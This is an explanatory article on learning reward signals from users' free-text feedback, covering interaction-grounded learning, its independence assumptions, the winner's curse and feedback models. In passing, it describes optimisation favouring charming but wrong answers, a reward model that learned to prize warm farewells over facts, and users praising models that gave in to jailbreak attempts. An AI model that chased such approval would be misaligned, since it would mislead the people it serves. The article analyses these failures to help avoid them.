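# Learning a reward from free-text human feedback, and when the constructed reward stays below the true one

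## The problem: words instead of scores

Learning from text feedback means improving an interactive system, such as a chatbot or a shop's online assistant, using what people write back to it. Most methods for improving such systems come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. In a game the reward is the score, but people in conversation seldom give one. They type "thanks, that works" or "no, I said size 9", or they leave, and designers have to turn this into a number before the usual methods can run.

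Deployed systems mostly receive indirect signals of this kind, such as short comments, thumbs up, and follow-up questions that hint at satisfaction (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*). Companies already train on these signals. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains on live user reactions in cycles of about five hours, and reported that this reduced dissatisfied follow-ups from users of one model by 3.13%.

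A reward constructed from free-text feedback can be too high or too low, and the two errors have very different consequences for a system that maximises it.

### One question, five answers

A shopper asks a shoe shop's assistant whether the blue trail shoe comes in size 9. The assistant can send one of five candidate answers. Only one of the five solves the shopper's problem. Among the others, for example, one quotes size 8 and another describes a different shoe. The shopper reads the answer the assistant sends and types a reaction.

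The question is the *context*, $x$, the information the assistant has when it chooses an answer. The answer it sends is the *action*, $a$. Its rule for choosing is the *policy*, $\pi$, which gives each of the five answers a probability, given the question. The *true reward*, $r$, is 1 if the answer succeeded and 0 if it failed. Researchers also call it the latent reward because the assistant never observes it. The assistant instead observes *text feedback*, $y$, but only for the answer it sent, so it learns nothing directly about the other four.

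Some answers are right only part of the time. For example, an answer that repeats the warehouse's stock figure is right when the figure is up to date. For such answers, the relevant quantity is the average true reward of answer $a$ to question $x$, $f^*(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x,a]$.

*Regret* measures how much a system loses while it learns. It is the total true reward that the best policy, $\pi^*$, would have earned over $T$ questions, minus what the system's own choices earned:

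$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^*(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f^*(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

If exactly one answer in five is right, an assistant that picks at random has an average regret of 0.8 per question, or 800 over 1,000 questions. If it picks at random for only the first 200 questions and answers correctly after that, its total regret averages 160. Calculating regret requires the true rewards, so a researcher with an answer key can do it but the assistant cannot.

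The example follows an experiment in Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, and gave each question one good answer from a large model and four bad answers from a model about a sixtieth of its size. The large model also simulated the user, writing a reaction to each answer under instructions to be satisfied with the good one and dissatisfied with the bad ones. Approval therefore goes with success in this dataset because of the instructions, which real shoppers don't receive.

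*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) has the same setup, in which the learner sees words but not the reward. This is a case of interaction-grounded learning, the name Xie, Langford and colleagues gave in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) to learning to act well from feedback of unknown meaning, without ever observing a reward.

### Two facts and two models

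The true reward and the text are facts about the conversation. A system that learns from them usually also contains two models, which are easy to confuse because both output a number that represents quality.

A *feedback model* estimates the true reward from the text feedback, usually along with the question. A *reward model* predicts the reward from a question and a candidate answer, before anyone has reacted to that answer. The shop's assistant needs a reward model to choose among five unsent answers, and a feedback model to produce the reward model's training labels.

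| | What it is | In the shoe example |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whether the answer succeeded; never observed | 0, because the answer offered size 8 |
| Text feedback | What the user wrote | "no, I said size 9" |
| Feedback model | Text in, estimate of the true reward out | Gives this reaction 0.05 |
| Reward model | Question and unsent answer in, prediction out | Gives the size 9 answer 0.9 |

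The *constructed reward* is whatever number the system ends up maximising in place of the true one. Either model may supply it.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) first used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, into five levels of satisfaction. They then dropped the ambiguous middle level and trained reward models on the remaining 186,000 or so labelled answers. These models did about as well on standard tests as reward models trained on human comparisons.

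Their work also gives a measure of how far an error in the first model can travel into the second. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and a feedback model that reads the complaint accurately will mark the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, some 0.3% of the data. When they retrained their smaller reward model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. (On harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the correction had a price too.)

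### How text differs from stars and from comparisons

With a star rating, the user picks a number from one to five, so no model has to interpret it. The rating is still feedback rather than the true reward, since a shopper can give five stars to an answer that later proves false. Ratings are also rarer, because few people rate anything unless asked, and asking interrupts them.

The text of a conversation only partly predicts the star rating a user gives it. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) used about 2,100 conversations that the participants had rated on a five-point scale. Given the full transcripts of two conversations with different ratings, a language model identified the higher-rated one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't necessarily make text a worse signal than ratings. Kongsilp (2026) notes in *Learning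 through Discernment* that in machine translation, users' implicit signals were more useful for learning than their star ratings.

Preference pairs are the usual raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting language models to human tastes. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model then learns scores $R$ such that

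$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. That is harmless for ranking answers, but it means the scores have no natural zero, and we can't say whether a score is above or below the true reward until something else sets that zero. Comparing pairs also requires someone to look at both answers, and the shopper saw only one.

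Text has two attractions. The first is that there is a lot of it, though how much depends on what counts as feedback. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% expressed no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 34 conversations from the same collection by hand and found feedback in 85 of 86 user messages from the fifth turn on. They counted a rephrased question or a request for missing detail as negative feedback, and their sample was tiny. Praise was rare in both studies, so a system that learns only from praise will have few examples, and treating the absence of praise as failure will mark down many good answers.

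The second attraction is that text is specific. A binary reward carries a single bit (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*), while a sentence can identify the mistake. From "No, I said size 9", the shop learns what went wrong and what would have been right. Reducing that sentence to a number removes most of this information. It is not obvious how much useful information is lost. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to improve a model's answers, they saw gains on short questions written for testing but none on longer, more complex ones.

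Free-text feedback has no built-in numerical scale. The most direct cues, which *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) concentrates on, are clear enough. They include "thank you!", "that's wrong" and the same question asked again. But there is no set rule for whether "ok" is worth 0.5 or 0.9. One shopper writes "fine" when delighted and another when giving up, and the same person may be curt at work and effusive at home. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail in excitement at dinner and the cartoon cat Garfield, who wags his in outrage at being served kibble. A fixed mapping from signals to rewards would mistake one animal's reaction for its opposite.

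### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

An *overestimate* is a constructed reward above the true one, and an *underestimate* is one below it. Suppose the right answer about the shoe is truly worth 1 and the other four are worth 0. The assistant estimates the right answer at 0.7 and three of the wrong answers at 0. The fourth wrong answer gets 0.8 because it is so apologetic and charming that shoppers thank the assistant for it. An assistant that sends the answer with the highest estimate will always send this wrong one. The underestimate of 0.3 alone would have been harmless, because 0.7 is still higher than 0.

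Overestimates do not need charming answers. Random noise is enough. Take 100 answers, all truly worth 0.5, and give each an estimate with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. Every estimate is correct on average, and so is the mean of all 100. But the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, so the highest estimate will be about

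$$0.5 + 2.5 \times 0.1 = 0.75$$

The assistant picks that answer, expects 0.75 and gets 0.5. Choosing the highest estimate creates the bias, because it favors answers whose estimates are too high. The expected maximum is 0.62 with five answers and 0.82 with a thousand, so searching more answers increases the shortfall. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, in the study of business decisions. Economists call a closely related effect the winner's curse.

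When the answers actually differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and the winner's curse is milder, but it can still be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep whichever version scored best on a fixed set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

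This is the argument for preferring a constructed reward that underestimates the true one. If no estimate exceeds the true reward, a worthless answer cannot be chosen because its reward was overestimated. The remaining risk is that the system underestimates the best answer so much that a worse one scores higher. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, unlabelled feedback is enough to build such a lower bound.

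### The estimation gap and the grounding gap

A constructed reward can differ from the true one for two reasons that call for different remedies. Write $\hat r$ for the constructed reward and $\tilde r$ for the value that a flawless reader with unlimited reactions from the same users would assign. Then

$$\hat r - r = (\hat r - \tilde r) + (\tilde r - r)$$

The first bracket is the *estimation gap*, which arises because the system has seen too few reactions to learn what they mean or how good each answer is. The noise in the 100-answer example is of this kind, and more data shrinks it. If each estimate averages 25 reactions, each correctly read as a success or a failure, its standard deviation is 0.1. With 2,500 reactions per answer, the standard deviation drops to 0.01 and the highest estimate falls from 0.75 to about 0.525.

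The data must also cover the answers that the system will choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on randomly collected data, but the decision it recommends achieves nothing. The model predicts a result close to the best possible, but optimisation has moved the decision into a region where data were sparse and the model was wrong.

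The second bracket is the *grounding gap*, the difference between what users say and what is true. Suppose the assistant tells the shopper that size 9 is in stock, based on last week's figures, and the shopper writes "perfect, thank you". The true reward is 0, but the shopper will not know until the order fails. No reader, however skilled, could recover the 0 from that message. If more shoppers thank the assistant for the same stale figure, the system becomes more certain of the wrong value.

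Kongsilp observed this gap almost in isolation. A small language model agent handled simulated customer-service requests and was retrained on the attempts that a separate feedback model accepted. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they often could not tell whether their request had gone through. The feedback model interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

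The grounding gap can make feedback too negative or too positive. The complaints about proper refusals make good answers look bad. Liu and colleagues found that users who were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules praised it when it complied, which makes bad answers look good. A large volume of feedback doesn't close the gap either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations, a hundred thousand of them with "love" reactions, to predict which messages from Meta's assistant would earn that reaction. Its top-scoring messages were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

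## Choosing what the feedback may depend on

A designer has to assume something about how users' words relate to success. Without such an assumption, even unlimited feedback does not close the grounding gap, and learning is impossible.

### Why an assumption is necessary

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) give a short argument for this in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*. Suppose every shopper replies by repeating the question and the answer word for word, and success depends only on those two things. The reply then contains everything that determines the reward, but the assistant learns nothing from it because it already had both. For any shop where a learning method succeeds, we can describe a second shop where the conversations are identical but different answers are right, so the method fails.

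Even informative replies can be ambiguous. Suppose shoppers write in a language the assistant doesn't know, replying "zan" after answer 3 and "pol" after the other four. Answer 3 may be the only right one, with "zan" meaning thanks, or the only wrong one, with "zan" being a complaint. Both readings fit the data however many conversations the shop collects, and the best policy under one is the worst under the other. This is the symmetry problem. Swapping success and failure everywhere, and the meanings of the words to match, leaves the data unchanged.

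The data fit both readings equally well, so choosing between them requires other information. A model already trained on English can supply it, because it has learned that "thanks" usually follows success. Methods without that knowledge mostly rely on failure being common. An assistant that picks at random among five answers succeeds 20% of the time if only answer 3 is right, and 80% of the time if only answer 3 is wrong. A shop that knows most random answers are wrong can rule out the second reading.

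AIhub's introduction calls these two requirements "consistent communication" and "rare rewards". The published methods differ mainly in what they count as consistent.

### Three independence assumptions

Researchers define consistency using conditional independence. The notation $y \perp a \mid r$ means that, among conversations with the same question and reward $r$, knowing the answer $a$ does not help predict the feedback $y$. If the question plays no part, only the reward has to be the same.

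In 2021 Xie and colleagues made the strictest assumption, that feedback depends on the reward alone:

$$y \perp x, a \mid r$$

Shoppers who write "great" after any success and "nope" after any failure satisfy the assumption, whatever they asked and the assistant replied. Some may write "great" after a failure, as long as this is equally common for every question and every answer. Xie and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has their own words for approval. The assumption excludes feedback like "no, I said size 9", which reveals what the shopper asked for.

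The 2022 paper lets feedback depend on the answer as well:

$$y \perp x \mid a, r$$

Now a shopper may write "the red boot? no" or "the red boot, perfect". The shopper's feedback may depend on which product the assistant offered and whether the offer succeeded, but not on what the shopper had asked for. The motivating case was a brain implant. A person imagines a number, a computer displays its guess, and the brain signal that follows reflects both the number displayed and the person's judgement of whether it is right.

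Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, let feedback depend on the context instead:

$$y \perp a \mid x, r$$

If the context identifies the shopper, each shopper can use a word such as "fine" in their own way, as long as they use it the same way whichever answer they received. Maghakian and colleagues worked on recommendation systems, where such differences between users are large. They cite one study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

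This version allows feedback like "no, I said size 9", since the 9 comes from the question and any wrong answer could lead to the same complaint. It does not allow "an 8 is too small", which only makes sense after an answer that offered size 8.

The strictest assumption implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. If we let feedback depend freely on the question, the answer and the reward together, the case of the shoppers who repeat the whole conversation arises again.

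It can be hard to tell which assumption fits ordinary chat. Peng and colleagues gave their labelling model "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" as one example of positive engagement. If the user had the dynamic case in mind from the start, the context-dependent assumption may hold. If something in the answer prompted the remark, and would have done so whatever the user had asked, the 2022 assumption may hold instead. If the remark depends on both the question and the answer, none of the three assumptions holds.

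### Comparing a policy with a bad one

The strictest assumption lets us compare policies without observing any rewards. Let $\psi$ be a decoder that turns each piece of feedback into a number between 0 and 1, the decoded reward. This decoder is a feedback model that must be learned without labels. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $V(\pi,\psi)$ for its average decoded reward. Let $m_1$ be the average decoded reward after a success and $m_0$ the average after a failure.

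Because feedback depends only on the reward, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same for every policy. A policy that succeeds a fraction $V(\pi)$ of the time therefore has the decoded value

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,m_1 + (1 - V(\pi))\,m_0$$

Now take a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that we know to be poor, such as answering at random, and subtract its decoded value. The lone $m_0$ cancels, which leaves

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

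We can calculate the left side from feedback. The right side is the true difference between the two policies multiplied by a slope, $\Delta\psi = m_1 - m_0$, which measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. With a fixed decoder and a positive slope, a better policy always has a higher decoded value.

The ranking is correct, but the numbers are not a lower bound. Suppose satisfied text decodes to 0.9 on average and unsatisfied text to 0.2. A policy with a true value of 0.1 then decodes to

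$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

which is nearly three times too high. Even a policy that always fails gets 0.2. The decoded value exceeds the true one for every policy that succeeds less than two thirds of the time, and falls below it for every policy that succeeds more often. We can't correct the scale without knowing $m_0$ and $m_1$, and measuring those requires labels.

(Subtracting the random policy's decoded value, 0.34 with five answers, does bring the average below the truth. But a perfect policy then scores only 0.56, and the argument still needs a positive slope that is the same for all questions and answers.)

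### Why random answers must usually fail

Xie and colleagues' 2021 method chooses the policy and decoder together to maximize the difference above. This brings back the symmetry problem, because two negative numbers also have a positive product. The search could find a policy worse than random and a decoder that decodes complaints as praise.

Suppose a perfect policy and a perfect decoder are available, along with their exact opposites. With five answers, one of them right, the random policy has a value of 0.2. The correct pair scores $(1 - 0.2) \times 1 = 0.8$ and the reversed pair scores $(0 - 0.2) \times (-1) = 0.2$, so the search picks the correct pair. If three of the five answers were right, the correct pair would score 0.4 and the reversed pair 0.6, so the search would pick the reversed pair, whose policy always answers incorrectly.

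With two answers, one right and one wrong, each pair scores 0.5, so the method has no basis for choosing. With three answers, the condition in the 2021 proof requires a decoder with a slope above 0.5. More wrong answers make the problem easier, at least in this respect.

The same reversal can misrank weak policies. For any policy worse than random, the best-scoring decoder is reversed, so a terrible policy can score higher than one slightly better than random. The ranking is reliable only for policies sufficiently better than the bad policy.

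This requirement is easy to break with current language models. If a shop draws all five candidate answers from one strong model, most may be right, which would make the random policy a good one. The Chatbot Arena experiment avoided this by putting one good answer among four bad ones.

### Learning while answering

To use this objective in a live system, Xie and colleagues wrote E2G, an algorithm that alternates between exploring and exploiting.

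1. Answer one question at random and store the question, the answer and the feedback.
2. Using all the stored random answers, find the policy and decoder with the largest decoded advantage over random answering.
3. Follow that policy for a number of questions, then return to step 1.

At first, step 3 covers no questions, because a decoder fitted to too little data may be reversed. About $2K^2/\eta^2$ purely random answers are needed, times a logarithmic factor, where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\eta$ is the margin by which the correct pair beats the worst possible reversed one. In the shoe shop, with a slope of 0.7, the margin is $0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.36$, so about 390 random answers are needed before the logarithmic factor. After that, the runs between random answers grow longer. Total regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per question shrinks towards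 zero.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The system was shown an image of a digit and guessed which digit it was. Its only feedback was another image, of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong, and it wasn't told which meant right. After 60,000 random guesses, it correctly identified 82.2% of new digits. A method trained on the true rewards reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%.

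Sorting the feedback images into two groups would also have worked in this test, but Xie and colleagues showed that sorting is not enough in general. They described ten versions of the task, one for each digit. In version 3, for example, a right guess produces an image of a 3 and a wrong guess produces an image of any other digit. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often in every version, so sorting cannot reveal which digit signals success. E2G's objective can identify that digit because it picks out feedback that a good choice of answers makes more frequent.

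Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, kept the strictest assumption but put it directly into the training objective. They measured dependence with mutual information, $I$, which is zero when one variable reveals nothing about another. The assumption is then equivalent to

$$I(Y; X, A \mid R) = 0$$

and they trained the decoder to bring this quantity close to zero, with its own decoded reward in place of $R$. A second term rewards decoders whose output is related to the question and answer, which excludes useless ones. On the digit task with clean feedback their method did about as well as E2G, at 81.6%. When they replaced 10% to 30% of the feedback images with misleading ones, it did better than E2G at every noise level, although results varied widely between runs.

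Hu and colleagues' method still has the symmetry problem, because a decoder $\psi$ and its opposite, $1-\psi$, can fit the objective equally well. They chose between the two by assuming that the data-collecting policy mostly failed, and kept whichever decoder gave that policy an average reward below 0.5.

### When feedback reveals the answer or the user

The 2021 objective fails if replies mention the answer. An assistant that recommends the red boot to everyone will see the words "red boot" in replies far more often than one that answers at random. The search for feedback that a policy makes more frequent may then select "red boot" as the sign of success. In a ten-answer example that Xie and colleagues constructed in 2022, the best policy has no decoded advantage over random answering, while a policy that always gives the same answer has a large one.

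The remedy is to treat each answer separately. In the conversations where the assistant recommended the red boot, all the replies may mention the boot, so its name no longer distinguishes them. If different kinds of question still tend to be followed by different kinds of reply, the only explanation the assumption allows is that the boot suits some of those questions and not others. The method looks for this correlation and learns a decoder from it, though it can't yet tell which kind of reply is the good one.

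To tell whether the decoder has swapped success and failure, the method needs a policy for each answer whose success rate with that answer is known to be clearly above or below one half. If random recommendations of the red boot mostly fail but the decoder labels most of them successes, the method reverses the decoder's labels.

Xie and colleagues tested this on 271 classification datasets, with feedback that contained both the system's guess and whether it was right. The new method averaged 35.7% accuracy, against 58.0% for a method that was given the true rewards. The 2021 method averaged 15.7%, which was worse than guessing the same category every time (25.3%). On the 83 larger datasets the new method reached 50.1%, so much of its shortfall came from a lack of data. Fitting a decoder for every answer needs a lot of data, and the amount required by the proof grows roughly with the cube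 of the number of answers. That may be acceptable for a system that chooses among twenty stock replies, but a chatbot that writes a new answer each time has no repeated answers to learn from.

If reactions vary with the user, the same word may be praise from one shopper and a complaint from the next, so the method can't pool replies across contexts in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues instead asked how well the feedback predicts which answer was given, once the context is known. If a shopper's reaction depends on the answer only through its success, then a reaction that strongly predicts one answer must be a sign of reward.

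A simulation tested whether the system could tell apart users who give words opposite meanings. It had 100 users and a vocabulary of 100 words, half meaning good and half meaning bad. Half the users reversed these meanings and used the bad words for success. The system separated both the users and the words into the correct two groups without being given any of this information.

On data from real users of a working recommendation system, the method sometimes learned to maximise obviously negative feedback, a problem that the simulation had left out. Most people ignore most recommendations, so a strong complaint can be as rare as strong approval, and a method that treats rare feedback as good will maximise both. AIhub illustrates such a rare negative reaction with a dog that shakes with fear only when the neighbour's lawnmower starts.

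Maghakian and colleagues therefore used three reward levels: 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied. To separate the two extremes, they gave the system a rule that identifies some complaints with certainty. For text, this could be a short list of unmistakable phrases, such as "I want a refund". The list need not be complete, but it means this version of the method still involves some labelling.

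They did not prove that their method works. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the first guarantee under this assumption, with the lower bound that later sections build on. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to conversations of several turns, with regret growing as $T^{3/4}$.

### Ruling out hypotheses

All these methods reduce a reply to a number and discard the rest. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Wanqiao Xu and colleagues instead have the learner use feedback to eliminate false descriptions of the problem.

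A text description of this kind, called a *hypothesis*, determines which actions would succeed. One hypothesis might be "the shopper wants the blue trail shoe in a men's 9" and another "the shopper wants any trail shoe in a women's 9". The learner doesn't know which is true, but it can work out how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true.

A *verifier* then compares each hypothesis with the feedback. It assigns a loss of 0 if the two are consistent and a positive loss, up to 1, if they conflict. A loss of 0 does not mean that the hypothesis is true. If a shopper rejects a women's 9, the second hypothesis gets a positive loss, while the first gets 0, as does every other hypothesis that the reply does not contradict.

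The remaining assumption is that feedback is *unbiased*. Write $\eta$ for a hypothesis and $\ell(a, y, \eta)$ for the verifier's loss. If $\eta$ is true, then no other hypothesis $\eta'$ may have a lower average loss, whatever the action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\ell(a, y, \eta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\ell(a, y, \eta')\big]$$

The verifier can misread individual replies, as long as its errors don't favour a false hypothesis on average. A constant bias adds a term to the regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Shoppers who reply "perfect, thank you" when given an outdated stock figure would create such a bias, because their thanks fit the false hypothesis that the shoe is in stock.

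These assumptions don't require random actions to fail. The tie between success and failure never arises, because the verifier is assumed to understand what people write. In practice the verifier is a language model, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the model interprets the feedback.

In return, the learner can use everything a reply contains. Xu and colleagues illustrate the gain with a puzzle whose solution is a sequence of $L$ steps, each chosen from a set $S$ of options. The reward is 1 only if every step is right. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest possible series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something new about the reward. The last column of the table below gives this length, approximately, for four steps with ten options each.

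| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows as | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 10,000 |
| "Your first mistake is in step 2" | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 40 |
| "Step 2 should have been this" | $L$ | 4 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

If the feedback is only "wrong", the learner may have to try every combination. If it also shows where the first mistake is, the learner can solve one step at a time, with up to ten tries for each. A correction removes the need for those tries. "No, I said size 9" is a correction, but if a method turns it into a 0, the learner may again have to try every combination.

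Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss so far is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis. Either the reward is as high as predicted, or the feedback counts against the hypothesis. Regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ in general, and as $\sqrt{T}$ when the loss has a suitable form.

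HELiX therefore deliberately acts on overestimates of the reward, which is the opposite of using a lower bound. This is safe as long as the feedback reveals an overestimate soon after the system acts on it. It is dangerous with the charming wrong answer, because shoppers keep thanking the assistant for it and their feedback doesn't reveal the error.

Xu and colleagues approximated the algorithm, HELiX, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. At each turn, the model proposed three hypotheses and the best action under each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. They tested it on Battleship and Minesweeper, with 20 turns and text feedback such as "a ship was hit but not sunk". HELiX earned more reward than the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action, especially in Minesweeper. It also beat a version that skipped the check for an action that all hypotheses agree on. HELiX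 used about four times as much text as the single-hypothesis approach, so part of its gain may come from extra computation.

They also checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. That is encouraging, but a game program always reports hits and misses correctly. Shoppers' feedback is less reliable, and these experiments don't show how well the method would work with it.

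### Which assumption for which feedback

The choice depends on what else a reply reveals, apart from whether the answer succeeded.

| What users write | Example | Suitable assumption | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same few signals from everyone, on any subject | "yes", "nope" | Feedback depends on the reward only: $y \perp x, a \mid r$ | At least three possible answers, most of them wrong |
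| Reactions that name the answer | "the red boot? no" | Reward and action: $y \perp x \mid a, r$ | A fixed set of answers, and for each one a policy known to succeed with it either mostly or rarely |
| Reactions that vary with the person or repeat the question | "fine"; "no, I said size 9" | Reward and context: $y \perp a \mid x, r$ | Random answers that mostly fail, and some certain complaints if users are often indifferent |
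| Reactions that refer to both question and answer | "I asked for a 9 and that's an 8" | None of the three; hypotheses and a verifier | A model that reads the replies without systematic error |
| Explanations and corrections | "step 2 is wrong, divide by 3" | Hypotheses and a verifier | The same, and a true hypothesis among the candidates |

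## Building a model that reads the feedback

A designer who uses a pretrained language model as the feedback model can tell praise from complaint even when most random answers succeed, but the model's reading errors become part of the constructed reward. The number of errors, and whether they are too generous or too harsh, depend on what input the model gets besides the reply, what scale it uses, whether it may decline to give a verdict, and how its output is used in training.

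### Sentiment and its target

Sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is, was an early way to get a number from a comment. The score can mislead because it doesn't identify which action the comment is about. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, collected comments from a game in which one player steered a robot to pick up coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and typed advice after every round. "Keep it up excellent" and "Top left would have been better" both received a sentiment score of +17. The second comment is about a choice the robot didn't make, so crediting the 17 points to its actual choice would reward a mistake.

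Sumers and colleagues therefore extracted two things from each comment: the sentiment, $\zeta$, and its target, a vector $\mathbf{f}$ marking the colours and shapes that the comment was about. For "good job", the target is whatever the robot had just collected. For "top left would have been better", it is the objects in that corner, and for "I think yellow is bad" it is the colour yellow. If $w$ holds the unknown value of each colour and shape, then

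$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^\top w, \sigma^2)$$

A comment's sentiment equals the total value of the things it mentions, plus noise. Each comment is one data point in a linear regression that estimates $w$.

In live games with human teachers, this learner averaged 34.7% of the best possible score. A second version added two assumptions about how people talk. It took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as approval, and it gradually lowered the value of anything the teacher left out. That version reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their own scores. The first assumption would suit a shopper who replies only "size 9". But the method needs a list of features in advance, which a chatbot's answers don't have, and a way to match words to those features. Handwritten patterns were enough for the game because it had only a few colours and shapes.

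### Labels for single steps

A language model can find the target of a comment without handwritten patterns. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi tested this in *From Words To Rewards* (2026) with 26 participants and a simulated robot that crosses a grid of 50 squares in ten steps, each to the right or up. Only the participants could see the path the robot was supposed to follow. Household objects on the grid served as shared reference points. After each attempt, a participant typed a comment, and the language model GPT-4o turned it into a list of squares, each labelled 1 if the comment implied that the square was on the path and 0 if it implied that the square was off the path. For example, "Go above the clock" becomes a 1 for the square above the clock.

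The robot kept a probability for every square, starting at 0.5. With the starting weights that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose, half an imaginary vote each way, a single positive label raises the estimate to

$$\frac{0.5 + 1}{0.5 + 0.5 + 1} = 0.75$$

and a single negative label lowers it to 0.25. The robot then took the route with the highest total, received another comment, and repeated this for four rounds.

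| What the robot learned from | Runs that found the exact path after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Comments, from participants who had instructions | 25.5% |
| The true reward of each step | 25.0% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Choices between two attempts | 0% |
| One sentiment score per attempt | 0% |
| The true total reward of each attempt | 0% |

One comment from an instructed participant cut the number of wrong steps by 42%, more than one round of true step rewards did. The true rewards covered only squares the robot had visited, but participants could comment on squares it had never tried. By the fourth round, the true step rewards were performing slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

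The weak result for sentiment is not evidence against Sumers and colleagues' 2020 method, which links sentiment to particular features. In the sentiment condition, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues asked participants only for an overall verdict, such as "it is horrible", and gave every square on the route the same score.

Without instructions on what to write, participants left comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which didn't help because the language model had no view of the path or the star. Two paragraphs of advice told them to avoid such references, not to compare attempts, and to say which steps or places were good or bad. This improved label accuracy by 19.1%, to 70.6%. Without the advice, comments worked no better than choices between two attempts.

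A shop can't send its customers two paragraphs on how to complain, so the results without instructions are probably the better guide to ordinary users. But even those participants could see the right path, unlike most shoppers, so the experiment has almost no grounding gap.

When five different language models read the same comments, the labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, and those that only one produced were correct 43% of the time. The designer of any feedback model can therefore compare labels from several language models and drop the ones they disagree on as unreliable.

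### What the model should see

In chat, the feedback model could read the user's reply alone, the question and the reply, or the question, the answer and the reply. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give their feedback model the assistant's action and whatever followed it, which may be a user's message or an error from a program. They query the model several times for a score of +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Kongsilp's feedback model, by contrast, receives the request, the user's words and the type of move the user made next, such as repeating the request or leaving, but never the answer.

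Some replies are hard to interpret without seeing the assistant's answer. "The second one, please" may be a choice from a list the assistant offered, or a correction to an assistant that picked the first. The argument for hiding the answer is that a model that sees it can score it instead of the user's reaction. A model that sees only the question and the reply must give the same score to any two answers that draw the same reply to the same question. If it also sees the answer, it may score a charming wrong answer above a plain one, whatever the user wrote.

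Peng and colleagues explicitly allowed their labelling model to check the quality of the answer when a user's reply was unclear, and to label the reply as positive engagement or as a rejection based on that. Those labels contain the labelling model's opinion and no feedback.

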